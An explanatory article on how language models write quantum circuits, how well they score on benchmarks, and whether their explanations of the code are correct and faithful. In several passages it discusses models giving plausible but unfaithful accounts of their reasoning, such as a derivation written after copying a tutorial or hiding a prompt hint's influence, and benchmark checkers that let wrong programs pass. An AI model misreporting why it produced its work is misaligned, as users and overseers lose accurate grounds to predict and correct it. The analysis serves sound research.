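# Explanations of AI-generated quantum code: what they should provide and whether they can be trusted

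## How does a language model write a quantum circuit?

Programs for a quantum computer are usually quantum circuits, which are sequences of gates and measurements that act on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Programmers write them in a dedicated language such as OpenQASM or with a Python library such as Qiskit, an open-source toolkit that IBM started. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now also write circuits from requests in plain English. They will also produce an explanation of what a circuit does if asked.

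A model's explanation of its circuit can fail in two different ways. It may misdescribe what the gates do, or it may describe them correctly but misreport why the model wrote this circuit rather than another. A patient reader can find the first kind of error by checking the description against the circuit, but checking the model's reasons requires evidence about the model. In both cases, it helps to know a little physics and how the model produces its code.

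### Qubits, gates and phase

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit's state is a weighted combination of the two, called a superposition and written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, are complex numbers that satisfy |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits.

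Gates change the amplitudes, and four of them are enough here:

- X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩.
- Z leaves |0⟩ alone and multiplies |1⟩ by −1.
- H, the Hadamard gate, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the plus state |+⟩, and turns |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, the minus state |−⟩. A second H undoes the first.
- CNOT acts on two qubits, a control and a target. It applies X to the target when the control is 1.

The plus and minus states differ only in a sign, and squaring removes the sign. Both give 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so repeating this measurement cannot tell them apart. Applying H just before measuring does, because the plus state then always gives 0 and the minus state always gives 1. The sign is a relative phase, a phase difference between parts of the state that later gates can make measurable. A global phase multiplies the entire state, and no measurement can detect it. *QCircuitEval*,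 the company Conductor Quantum's own benchmark for quantum code, gives the example of the gates S and RZ(π/2), which differ only by a global phase and so count as the same operation.

Testing a circuit only by running it and counting results can miss a wrong sign. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory audit of quantum-code benchmarks, discusses a task that asks for the three-qubit state (|011⟩ − |100⟩)/√2. A program that prepared the same state with a plus sign would produce the same frequencies, half 011 and half 100.

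### A worked example: Bernstein-Vazirani

The Bernstein-Vazirani algorithm finds a hidden string of bits, s, by querying a function f(x). The function adds up the bits of x at the positions where s has a 1, then returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. A classical program has to query f once for every bit of s, but the quantum circuit needs only one query.

Take three data qubits, q0, q1 and q2, and one helper qubit, q3. Let the hidden string have a 1 at positions q1 and q2 and a 0 at q0. In Qiskit the circuit looks like this:

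```python
from qiskit import QuantumCircuit

qc = QuantumCircuit(4, 3)
qc.x(3)
qc.h([0, 1, 2, 3])
qc.cx(1, 3)
qc.cx(2, 3)
qc.h([0, 1, 2])
qc.measure([0, 1, 2], [0, 1, 2])
```

Every qubit starts as |0⟩. The X and H on the helper qubit, q3, put it in the minus state, and the other H gates put the data qubits in the plus state. The two `cx` lines are CNOTs, with the control listed first, and together they implement the hidden function. In OpenQASM, the first would be `cx q[1], q[3];`. Each data qubit then gets another H before the measurement.

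The CNOTs are the puzzling part. By definition a CNOT changes its target, and here the target is the helper, which the program never measures. So how does the answer end up in q1 and q2? Apply X to the minus state and see what happens: its two terms trade places, giving (|1⟩ − |0⟩)/√2, which is −|−⟩. The helper is still in the minus state, but a sign has appeared. Writing the control first, the CNOT therefore does this:

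|0⟩|−⟩ → |0⟩|−⟩

|1⟩|−⟩ → −|1⟩|−⟩

The control is in the plus state, so that sign applies only to its |1⟩ term. This changes the control from plus, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, to minus, (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and leaves the helper unchanged, an effect physicists call phase kickback. If the control were definitely 1, the sign would be a global phase, which no measurement can detect. The last H on each qubit turns q1 and q2 from minus to 1 and returns q0, which no CNOT acted on, to 0.

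In terms of amplitudes, the CNOTs leave each of the eight strings x with amplitude (−1)^(x₁+x₂)/√8, so each has probability 1/8. A measurement at this point would give uniformly random results, just as it would without the CNOTs. All of the information is in the signs until the last layer of H gates makes it measurable.

Qiskit's bit order, which is a matter of convention rather than physics, can also cause mistakes. The measurement gives 0 for q0, 1 for q1 and 1 for q2. A reader who puts q0 first will expect 011, but Qiskit prints 110 because it puts the highest-numbered bit on the left, the way ordinary binary numerals do (programmers call this little-endian order). Both strings describe the same result. If a user asks for hidden string 011, meaning q0 first, and the model attaches the CNOTs to q0 and q1 by mistake, Qiskit will print 011. The output will look correct even though the circuit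 hides the wrong string. For this reason, Conductor Quantum specifies the bit order in its prompts and fails any program that reverses it.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or symbols. *Qiskit Code Assistant* (Dupuis, Buratti and colleagues, 2024) describes an early IBM model for quantum code with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same request should give much the same code each time. In many benchmark runs, the software sometimes picks less likely tokens, so one request can yield several different circuits.

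In the example above, after the model has written `qc.cx(1,` the next argument must be a qubit number. The correct number is 3, but the program would also run with 0 or 2. Nothing in this loop executes the circuit unless the surrounding software gives the model a simulator to call.

The model also cannot delete what it has written. Seefried and colleagues show an odd consequence of this in a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to prepare a four-qubit W state (an equal superposition of the four strings that contain a single 1). The model twice began a construction, abandoned it and wrote a line of code that empties the circuit. Its third attempt was exactly right. In another sample, the model also abandoned its first construction, but it ended up with four unequal probabilities.

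Many current models write a reasoning trace before the code. Because the model conditions on this trace, it can influence the code that follows, but it doesn't always help. Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026), in *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, gave 16 models a set of exercises under seven prompts, one of which asked for explicit reasoning before the code. Three models did best with that prompt, by 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points. The other 13 did better with some other prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 11.1 points. Programs written after requested reasoning crashed on undefined names 245 times, compared with 61 times when the prompt contained five solved examples instead. Cruz-Benito and Faro suspect that the code referred to variables that existed only in the reasoning. However, some of these models may reason before answering any prompt, so the results under the other prompts may not show how they perform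 without reasoning.

Reasoning also uses tokens. When Seefried and colleagues tested GPT-5 on IBM's Qiskit HumanEval benchmark, 41.9% of its answers contained no code. Nearly all of those had stopped at exactly 2,048 tokens, presumably before the model started writing the program.

### Training an assistant for Qiskit

Qiskit changes quickly and often drops old functions, so a model that learned from several years of public code will have learned much code that no longer runs. To address this, IBM trains its own models. In 2024 Dupuis and colleagues took a general code model with 20 billion parameters and continued its training on Qiskit programs and notebooks from GitHub. They removed deprecated code and anything not updated since 2022, and repeated material from the official Qiskit repositories more than ten times. They then trained the model on questions, answers and conversations. Its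 score on an early version of Qiskit HumanEval rose from 20.79% to 46.53%.

A year later Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant*, added methods that learn from running the code. They again started with extra training on Qiskit material, and merged the result with a version of the base model that follows instructions. From there they tried several routes:

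- **Fine-tuning on explanations.** Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an account of the quantum principles behind each of about 10,000 problems whose code had already passed its tests. The new model learned to write such an account first, inside "think" tags, and then the code.
- **Preference training.** The model saw about 4,900 pairs of programs, one that passed and one that failed. The team picked the failing program that most resembled the passing one, so that the model would learn small but fatal differences.
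- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a sandbox ran them on a simulator or on quantum hardware, and training favoured the answers that passed more unit tests. A second reward, with a tenth of the weight, went to answers in the required format of reasoning followed by code.

Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is true. A model can earn both in full with a muddled account of the physics, as long as the tags are in place and the tests pass. DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations in the fine-tuning data for problems that already had a working solution, so they played no part in producing the code beside them. Dupuis and colleagues noticed that the models trained on explanations offered more background but tended to make more coding errors. The variant that scored highest on the harder version of Qiskit HumanEval, at 28.48%, was trained without the explanations.

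The documentation for IBM's *Qiskit Code Assistant* lists a newer model as current, built on Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters.

### How often the code is right

Benchmarks mostly report Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. *QuanBench* (Guo, Wang and Zhao, October 2025) tested nine models on 44 tasks, most of them textbook algorithms, and the best two reached a Pass@1 of 38%. No model solved more than 50% of the tasks, even with five attempts at each.

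Scores a year later are much higher, though how much higher depends heavily on the test. In May 2026, Cruz-Benito and Faro tested 16 models on 350 exercises from a Microsoft teaching course. With each model's most favourable prompt, scores ranged from 32.3% to 83.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. The models averaged 82.1% on Simon's algorithm, a standard textbook topic, but only 34.4% on translating a logic puzzle into a form that Grover's search algorithm can solve. They averaged 40.3% on measurement, which the course introduces early.

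The newest figures for frontier models come from Seefried and colleagues (October 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved 98.7% of the Standard tasks in Qiskit HumanEval and 63.8% of the Hard ones. The Hard version removes the import lines and the function skeleton, but the underlying task can be identical. One Hard task asks for an empty circuit with a given number of qubits. A good part of the gap therefore reflects knowledge of the library rather than harder quantum mechanics. On longer problems that the Oak Ridge team wrote from scratch, Astra solved over 90% in two topics but 13.3% in simulating many-particle systems, where no model exceeded 32%.

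Conductor Quantum reports that GPT-5.6-sol scored 92.67% on the core tasks of QCircuitEval, the company's own benchmark, which it calls saturated. The figure comes from a vendor that uses the benchmark to develop its own product. However, the grading looks strict on paper, because it compares behaviour with an independently derived target and rejects programs that simply write down the expected answer.

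Claude Fable 5.1 now scores 60.0% on QuanBench's 44 tasks, but this can't be cleanly compared with the 38% from 2025. Seefried and colleagues found serious faults in the evaluator, chiefly in an enlarged version with 117 tasks. Some tests never ran, so a deliberately wrong program could pass. An empty program could also pass because it inherited the reference solution, and a correct one could fail because the reference solution needed a missing library. The researchers want all QuanBench results rerun before anyone treats them as measurements.

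The same model can score very differently on the same test. IBM reports that its current Qiskit model scores 47.02% on the Standard tasks and 32.45% on the Hard ones, whereas Seefried and colleagues measured 67.2% and 23.4%. The two groups used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. The specialised model is now well behind the best general ones on either set of scores.

Translating a quantum program into another language is a separate skill from writing one, since the model starts from a working program. *Large Language Models for Quantum Code Translation* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on converting 43 of the QuanBench programs from Qiskit into PennyLane, another Python library, and into Microsoft's language Q#. Pass@1 ranged from 16.28% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, into Q#) to 72.33% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, into PennyLane). Nearly three quarters of the failures were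 answers that contained no program or programs that didn't compile. Only 9.0% were programs that ran but failed a test, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well the models understand quantum mechanics.

None of these figures measures explanations. The standard prompts at Oak Ridge and in the QuantumKatas study told the models to leave explanations out.

### What goes wrong

Some errors are mundane, such as outdated library calls. Guo and colleagues found that six of the nine models they studied used the `cu1` gate, which newer versions of Qiskit have replaced with `cp`. Seefried and colleagues report a related failure in which Claude Opus 4.6 imported a real Qiskit class from a module that doesn't contain it, and the program crashed before it built anything.

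Other programs break the rules of circuit construction. The typical error in QuanBench was a CNOT with the same qubit as control and target, which every model produced at least once. Qiskit rejects such a gate, so the user at least learns of the mistake.

Wrong logic is both more common and harder to spot. It was the largest category of error for Guo and colleagues, who often saw models build the wrong oracle (the part of the circuit that marks the answer) for Grover's algorithm. Cruz-Benito and Faro sorted 17,460 failed runs by the error that Python raised. In 43.0% of them the program ran and gave the wrong result, while 31.6% had faulty imports, names or syntax and 13.6% misused Qiskit's own functions. Wrong results dominated among the frontier models, which have mostly stopped making the mistakes that crash a program.

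A small mistake can make the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit return the wrong string. If the line `qc.x(3)` is missing, the helper starts in the plus state instead of the minus state. X does nothing to the plus state, so no sign reaches q1 or q2, and the circuit prints 000 every time. Swapping control and target in both CNOTs instead also makes it print 000. Neither program raises an error, and a user who doesn't already know the hidden string can't tell from the output that anything is wrong.

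## What would count as explaining why the model wrote this circuit?

Leaving out `qc.x(3)` breaks the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit, so a user might well ask the model why the line is there. One good answer is that this line and the H after it put the helper qubit in the minus state. Another is that the user wanted a circuit that finds the hidden string in one query, and this design can do that only with the helper in the minus state. The model may also have continued a familiar pattern, if tutorials on the algorithm usually have this line here.

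These answers address three separate questions: what the circuit does, why it is a good answer to the request, and what caused the model to write it. A reader can check what the circuit does from the gates alone. Checking whether it is a good answer also requires the request, and perhaps some alternatives to compare. Both answers would be just as true if a student had written the program, but the cause is a fact about the model. Two models could write identical programs, one by working out the phases and the other by reproducing a tutorial, and nobody could tell from the code which model had done which.

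### Correct, plausible and faithful

An explanation is correct when its statements about the circuit are true. It is plausible when readers find it convincing, and faithful when it reports the factors that produced the model's output.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations of language-processing systems in general from faithful ones, which they define as accurately reflecting the model's reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will act on grounds the program never used, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case.

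Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. A reader who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need it, so readers' ratings measure plausibility. Comparing the explanation with a correct reference answer doesn't help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong output should contain the wrong reasoning. Better decisions by people who see the explanations are also weak evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with more sensible-looking highlights, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. A physicist who approves a model's account of phase kickback has likewise confirmed that the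 account is correct without learning how the model wrote the circuit.

A coherent explanation isn't much evidence that the answer is right, either. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) ran seven models on four general reasoning benchmarks and used a classifier to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences of the models' reasoning. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this measure of coherence had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy, although a modest correlation could go undetected with so few data points.

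"Reflects the model's reasoning" is still a vague standard. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into several requirements. Each step should be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite would leave the model's answer unchanged. The answer should also causally depend on the stated reasoning. In the paper's example, a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains a false hint that these add up to 32. A model that copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint has left out the real source of its answer.

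The explanation should also be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause, but it doesn't have to describe every internal computation. Completeness lets a reader predict what the model will do when one of those causes changes.

For quantum code, it is more useful to separate whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning from whether that reasoning is sound, because a model can reach a working circuit through a physical mistake. In the first version of their paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) called an explanation faithful only if it was both procedurally correct and accurate about the model's decision process. In the 2026 version, they call soundness "not a strict requirement" because the model can itself reason badly, though they still list it among properties they describe as jointly necessary. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026)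 also separate the two properties. They use "validity" for sound steps and point out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong.

Completeness is the more contested requirement. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that any account in words has to compress a computation spread across a large network, so it will always leave something out. They would call an explanation that omits an influential factor incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. For example, a model might truthfully report that it placed the CNOTs according to the hidden string, but not mention that it copied everything else from an example in the prompt. This account is unfaithful under the definition that Barez and colleagues use if the example was critical, but Zaman and Srivastava could accept it as true but partial.

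Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested avoiding this kind of dispute by grading faithfulness on a scale instead of as pass or fail. An explanation method might be faithful enough to be useful for one model, task or kind of input but not for another. They doubt anyone will find a strictly faithful method, because every summary loses information.

### The counterfactual test

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by changing a factor it cites as decisive and checking that the output changes.

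Suppose the model's explanation is that it attached the CNOTs to q1 and q2 because the user's string has 1s there. The tester changes the string so that the 1s fall at q0 and q2, then asks again. One CNOT should move from q1 to q0, and if neither moves, the explanation was wrong about the model. The tester can also delete something the explanation never mentioned, such as the name of a textbook. If the circuit changes, the explanation was incomplete. Outputs vary from run to run, so the tester needs many outputs from each version of the prompt.

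This version of the test is rather easy to pass, because a model that had learned the tutorial as a template, with blanks for the positions of the 1s, would also move the CNOTs. Their movement shows only that the model used the string. "Recalling a tutorial" could mean either of two things that Nwadike and colleagues distinguish. Memorization is near-exact reproduction and typically survives only small changes in wording, while looser associations hold up under paraphrase.

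To find out whether the model derived the circuit or filled in a template, the tester needs a request for which the two methods produce different circuits. The tester could tell the model that another part of the program has already put the helper in the minus state. A model that works from the phases should then leave out the X and H on q3, while a model that fills in the template will include them. Those gates will turn the helper's state into |1⟩, apart from a global phase, and the circuit will return the hidden string half the time and 000 the other half. Including the gates doesn't prove that the model used a template, however, because it may have overlooked the sentence about the helper.

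It also matters whether the explanation comes before or after the code. An explanation requested after the code can't have caused it, though it may still describe the cause accurately. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore separates "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reflect the decision process, from "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the output to depend on the written reasoning. A tester can check a post-hoc explanation by changing the request, but can edit the reasoning and see how the code changes only when the model writes the reasoning first.

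The results can mislead in both directions. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have several routes to one answer, so blocking one may not change the answer. In their example, a model finding √144 still answers 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted. Likewise, a model that remembers the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit and can also work it out might write the same gates after the physics is removed from its reasoning trace. Conversely, the output may change only because the edited trace looks so unlike the model's own writing.

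### Four explanations of one circuit

Correctness and faithfulness can vary independently. Every example in the table below uses the working Bernstein-Vazirani circuit, and the user has asked for hidden string 011 with q0 first. The explanations and the histories behind them are invented.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "The helper is in the minus state, so each CNOT puts a sign on its control. Your string has 1s at q1 and q2, so I put the CNOTs there." The model did place the gates by working through the phases. | The same derivation, word for word. The model reproduced the circuit from a tutorial and wrote the derivation afterwards. |
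| **Incorrect** | "Qiskit prints q0 on the left, so I put the CNOTs on q1 and q2 to make it print 011." The model did use this rule, which is false. The circuit prints 110. | "The helper qubit stores the parity and is then read out." The model reproduced the circuit from a tutorial. The program never measures the helper. |

The two correct explanations are identical, so no reader can tell them apart from the text alone, however much physics they know. Telling them apart would require further requests to the model or some way of examining its internals.

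The claim about parity is false but very plausible, because it is almost true of a different circuit. If the data qubits held ordinary bits and the helper started at 0, the two CNOTs would set the helper to the parity of q1 and q2, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Anyone trained on classical logic will recognise this idea. In the actual circuit the helper stays in the minus state, so measuring it would give 0 or 1 at random.

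The mistaken rule about printing order does no harm here because the user gave the string with q0 first, so the 1s belonged at q1 and q2 anyway. But if the user next asks for a program that makes Qiskit print 011, the same rule will put the CNOTs on the same qubits, and Qiskit will print 110 again. A user who has read the faithful explanation can predict this error and correct the rule in the prompt.

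A small test offers some evidence on how recognizing an algorithm relates to working out a circuit's output. Farias, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Programming Quantum Circuit Parameters with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-6 Astra five Bernstein-Vazirani circuits, each in three equivalent forms: standard gates, a restricted set of gates, and a deliberately disguised version. The model had no tools and couldn't run the circuits. It predicted the right output string in all 15 cases. It named the algorithm for all five circuits in standard form, but for only two of the five in each of the other forms.

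Astra's predictions therefore didn't depend on naming the algorithm, at least in these circuits. However, the sample is small, and the model was reading circuits someone else had written. Farias and colleagues say the results neither rule out patterns learned in training nor show that the model's explanations are faithful.

### Which uses need which property

A user who wants to run the circuit needs a correct explanation, because it will guide what they check and change. Whether the explanation is also faithful makes no difference to the output. A student who wants to learn the algorithm also needs a correct explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical parallel, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar training cases and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The doctor can still use the justification to understand and verify the diagnosis.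 They add that the doctor may come to trust the model too much, and that systematic errors can stay hidden until someone examines how the model reaches its diagnoses.

Anyone who has to predict the model's next answer, or find the source of a recurring error, needs a faithful explanation. Suppose a coding assistant keeps swapping the control and target qubits of CNOT gates. The cause might be a bad example in its standing instructions, which a developer can fix in a minute, or something in the training data. A correct explanation of how CNOT works won't help the developer tell which.

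A faithful explanation may still be useless for learning physics. An accurate report that the model followed a tutorial pattern would not teach the student anything about phase kickback. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a related point about models that scientists train to study a phenomenon. Testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model, and testing reliability means comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, but neither test establishes that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

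### Is it enough to explain the circuit?

There is a good case for ignoring the model's reasons, because we can test code, simulate it and sometimes prove it correct without knowing where it came from. Duede (2022) defends a general version of this view in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. He relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. He argues that a model nobody understands can contribute freely to discovery, provided that people justify the result by means other than those that produced it.

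One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from the knot's geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then found the three geometric quantities that contributed most to its accuracy and used them to formulate a conjecture. They didn't need to understand the network or even trust it, because its accuracy played no part in proving the relationship.

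Small quantum circuits fit this picture well. Anyone can follow the eight amplitudes of the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit with pencil and paper, whoever or whatever wrote it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Explainable Quantum Program Repair with Verifiable Proof Traces* that an explanation should be judged by whether it can be validated against the circuit's behaviour. They define "faithful" as accepted by an automatic verifier, which is different from being faithful to the model.

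Duede accepts that opacity matters when people treat a model's output as a finding with nothing else to support it. The argument for looking only at the code therefore depends on an independent check, which requires a statement of what the program should do. Under the formal definition that Li and colleagues use, a program is correct only relative to a specification, such as a set of tests, a reference program or a required degree of equivalence. In their experiments, they could use the original circuit as the reference because they had created the bugs themselves. Someone who types a request in English usually has no such reference.

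Even good tests leave many design choices open, such as how to encode the oracle. The Bernstein-Vazirani circuit also works without a helper qubit. Placing Z gates on q1 and q2 between the two layers of H gates gives the same string with one qubit fewer, so a test that compares the printed strings passes both versions. The shorter circuit is neater for a demonstration, but if the real function later arrives as a component that flips a helper qubit whenever f(x) is 1, it will fit only the longer one.

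Another choice is the layout, which assigns each qubit in the program to a physical qubit on the chip. On many processors, two-qubit gates work only between neighbours. If q3 isn't next to both q1 and q2, the compiler has to move data with SWAP gates, each of which typically takes three CNOTs and adds noise. A noiseless simulator gives the same answer for good and bad layouts.

The choice of ansatz is harder still. An ansatz is a circuit template with adjustable angles, which programmers use to search for, say, a molecule's lowest energy. A poor template may be unable to reach that energy whatever the angles. In another experiment, Farias and colleagues fixed the template and asked Astra for the angles, up to 468 of them for 12 qubits. On randomly generated energy problems, Astra's angles generally gave energies further above the true minimum than a conventional optimiser's did. But nobody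 knew the lowest energy the template could reach, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of any gap came from the template and how much from the angles.

A defender of the code-only view can reply that these are still questions about the circuit. Anyone can count the SWAPs in a layout, and if the count is low, it doesn't matter why the model chose it. This is a fair reply, so incomplete specifications give users a reason to want more than a passed test, but not necessarily a reason to care how the model arrived at the circuit.

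The model's reasons are most useful for choices that the user can't easily check. Suppose a model writes an ansatz with five layers and explains that five layers suit the size of the molecule. If that was the reason, the user has an argument to examine. But if the model used five because an example in the prompt did, the choice didn't take the molecule into account, and the user would do well to try three and eight layers before paying for time on a quantum processor.

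## What should users and regulators require of an explanation?

Programmers rarely put such worries in terms of faithfulness. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) asked employees of a large technology company what they would want to know about a model that writes code for them. The most common questions were about what to type in and what would come out. Questions about why the model had produced a particular piece of code ranked seventh out of eleven.

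### What programmers ask

Sun and colleagues ran nine online workshops, each a little over an hour long, with 43 participants. They describe all the participants as software engineers, though only 17 had that job title. Most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects. All but three participants had worked with AI before, because the organisers gave preference to volunteers who had.

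Each workshop dealt with one of three uses: translating code from one language to another, completing code from a comment or a function name, and writing code from a request in plain English. Participants met a fictional engineer called Alex and saw real output from a model. They wrote down what Alex would want to know, grouped similar questions together and voted for the most important ones. None of the tasks involved quantum code. The translation workshops used a program that turns integers into Roman numerals. The model's translation had a subtle bug, which the facilitator pointed out to see how people would react.

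The researchers sorted the questions into 11 categories. The table lists the categories in order of how often people asked about them, which may differ from how they voted. The quantum questions on the right are invented.

| | Category | A question from the workshops | A quantum counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | "How specific does the input need to be to get a good output?" | Do I have to say which qubit comes first? |
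| 2 | Output | "Will there be automated tests generated?" | Will I get Qiskit or OpenQASM? |
| 3 | How the model works overall | "How exactly does it generate code?" | Does it simulate the circuit before answering? |
| 4 | Performance | "How confident is the AI about the solution?" | How often does it build the right oracle? |
| 5 | How to get better output | "How can I get the AI to write more efficient code?" | How do I ask for fewer CNOTs? |
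| 6 | Control | "Can I tune the translation?" | Can I limit it to the gates on my chip? |
| 7 | Why, or why not | "Why did the AI think that its code satisfied the requirement?" | Why is there an X on q3? |
| 8 | Data | "What data was this trained on?" | Did it learn from current Qiskit code? |
| 9 | System requirements and impact | "What is the energy consumption for using the model?" | Which simulator do I have to install? |
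| 10 | Limitations | "What scenarios does it cover or not cover?" | Can it write error-correcting circuits? |
| 11 | What if | "What to return if the input is invalid?" | What changes if the string has four bits? |

Questions about input made up about 16% of the total. They were not prominent in an earlier catalogue of questions about decision-support AI systems, whose input is often fixed. Someone who asks for code can phrase the request in many ways, and the phrasing affects the result.

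Programmers may still care about a model's reasons even though "why" questions ranked low. Sun and colleagues found that people usually asked these questions after a surprising or suspicious output, and a workshop built around one prepared example offers few surprises. A programmer whose Bernstein-Vazirani circuit keeps unexpectedly printing 000 will probably ask "why" sooner.

Participants mostly wanted information they could use to get better code. One doubted that this was worth the trouble and asked how having to learn to structure requests would differ from learning a programming language.

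The less experienced participants generally asked fewer questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that these participants may find it harder to recognise or express what they need to know. Quantum programming has many details that a newcomer wouldn't think to ask about. For example, a student who has never heard of Qiskit's bit order won't know to ask which way round to read the result, so a good explanation has to include this without being asked.

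### Four features the researchers tried out

Sun and colleagues also showed participants mock-ups of four features that might answer some of these questions. The first was a fact sheet about the model, left mostly blank for participants to fill in. They most often asked for examples of inputs with the resulting outputs, and for tutorials. They also wanted measures of the generated code, such as its correctness and efficiency, and the licence terms for using it.

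Another mock-up put a wavy underline beneath any line of code in which the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Earlier research had shown how to estimate this confidence by combining the probabilities of the tokens in the line. Participants thought the underline would direct their attention to weak code, but they also wanted to know what the uncertainty was about, since a line can be correct but slow, and which alternatives the model had considered. Some wanted the tool to stop and ask them. One suggested that it describe what the code does, so that users could compare the description with their request.

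This kind of underlining could miss serious errors in quantum code. A model that has learned the wrong bit order may assign high probability to every line it writes, so none would be underlined.

The attention display let users select a piece of code and see which earlier words the model had weighted most heavily when writing it. Participants expected it to help them find which part of a request to change. Some preferred to select whole lines or functions, and others wanted a written explanation alongside the colours. Their approval is evidence that the display is plausible and useful, but not that it is faithful.

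The last feature, "social transparency", would show how colleagues use the same tool. Participants wanted to know which errors others had run into, how they had tested the output, and whether a piece of code came from the AI or from a colleague. This might help a quantum team a lot with little effort. For example, if the assistant tends to reverse bit strings, a shared note would save people time even if nobody knew the cause.

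### After chat assistants and agents

The study appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Its examples came from TransCoder, a research model for translating code, and an early version of GitHub Copilot. Most software engineers had no experience with such tools at the time. Today, a user who wonders whether an assistant can write tests will just ask it for some. Questions about what input a tool accepts are probably less urgent now for the same reason.

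Coding agents raise questions that the participants had little reason to ask. An agent can edit a file, run a simulator, read the error and try again several times before it reports back. The user may want to know which commands it ran, how many attempts failed, and whether the result it reports came from the final version of the circuit. Users can also ask "why" more easily than before, but the assistant's reply is itself generated text and may not give the actual reason.

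Research on explainable AI for software offers limited guidance on generated code because little of it studies code generation. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 studies and found that 68% concerned software maintenance, especially defect prediction. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) reviewed 108 papers published up to 2024 and counted 19 on predicting defects, 14 on detecting vulnerabilities and only seven on program synthesis, the task closest to writing code from a request.

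Cao and colleagues found no agreement on how to evaluate explanations either. Many papers tested only particular properties, such as coherence, or relied on the researchers' own sense of what makes a good explanation.

### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, has proposed a more general yardstick. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accept that some AI systems may not need to explain themselves. For those that should, they propose four principles:

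- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or for its process.
- *Meaningful*: the intended readers can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the process that led to it.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

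A fluent but false comment is a good test of these principles. In one of the mock-ups that Sun and colleagues used, a comment describes a function that counts prime numbers, but the code underneath only tests whether a single number is prime. The previous section gave a quantum example, in which the comment "The helper qubit stores the parity and is then read out" was attached to a circuit that never measures its helper.

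That comment satisfies the first principle, which sets no standard of quality, and the second, provided that readers understand it. Whether it satisfies explanation accuracy depends on how the model produced the circuit, because Phillips and colleagues mean accuracy about the system's own process, which is close to what "faithful" means here. If the model copied the circuit from a tutorial, the comment misreports the process and fails. If the model did place its gates with the mistaken idea that the helper stores the parity, the comment reports that idea accurately and passes, even though it misleads readers about the code.

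Phillips and colleagues treat the accuracy of the system's decision separately. Checking that accuracy wouldn't catch the comment either, because the circuit works. The knowledge limits principle, under which a system should identify cases where its answers aren't reliable, is more likely to catch it. A system can do this with an internal confidence threshold, but a model that is confidently wrong would meet the threshold.

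The gap probably comes from the kind of system Phillips and colleagues mainly had in mind. Their examples include loan decisions and a program that identifies birds. For an answer such as "approved" or "cardinal", the only thing to explain is how the system arrived at it. An explanation of a circuit can also describe what its parts do, and that description can be wrong. Anyone who applies the NIST principles to generated code therefore has to add a requirement that statements about the code be true.

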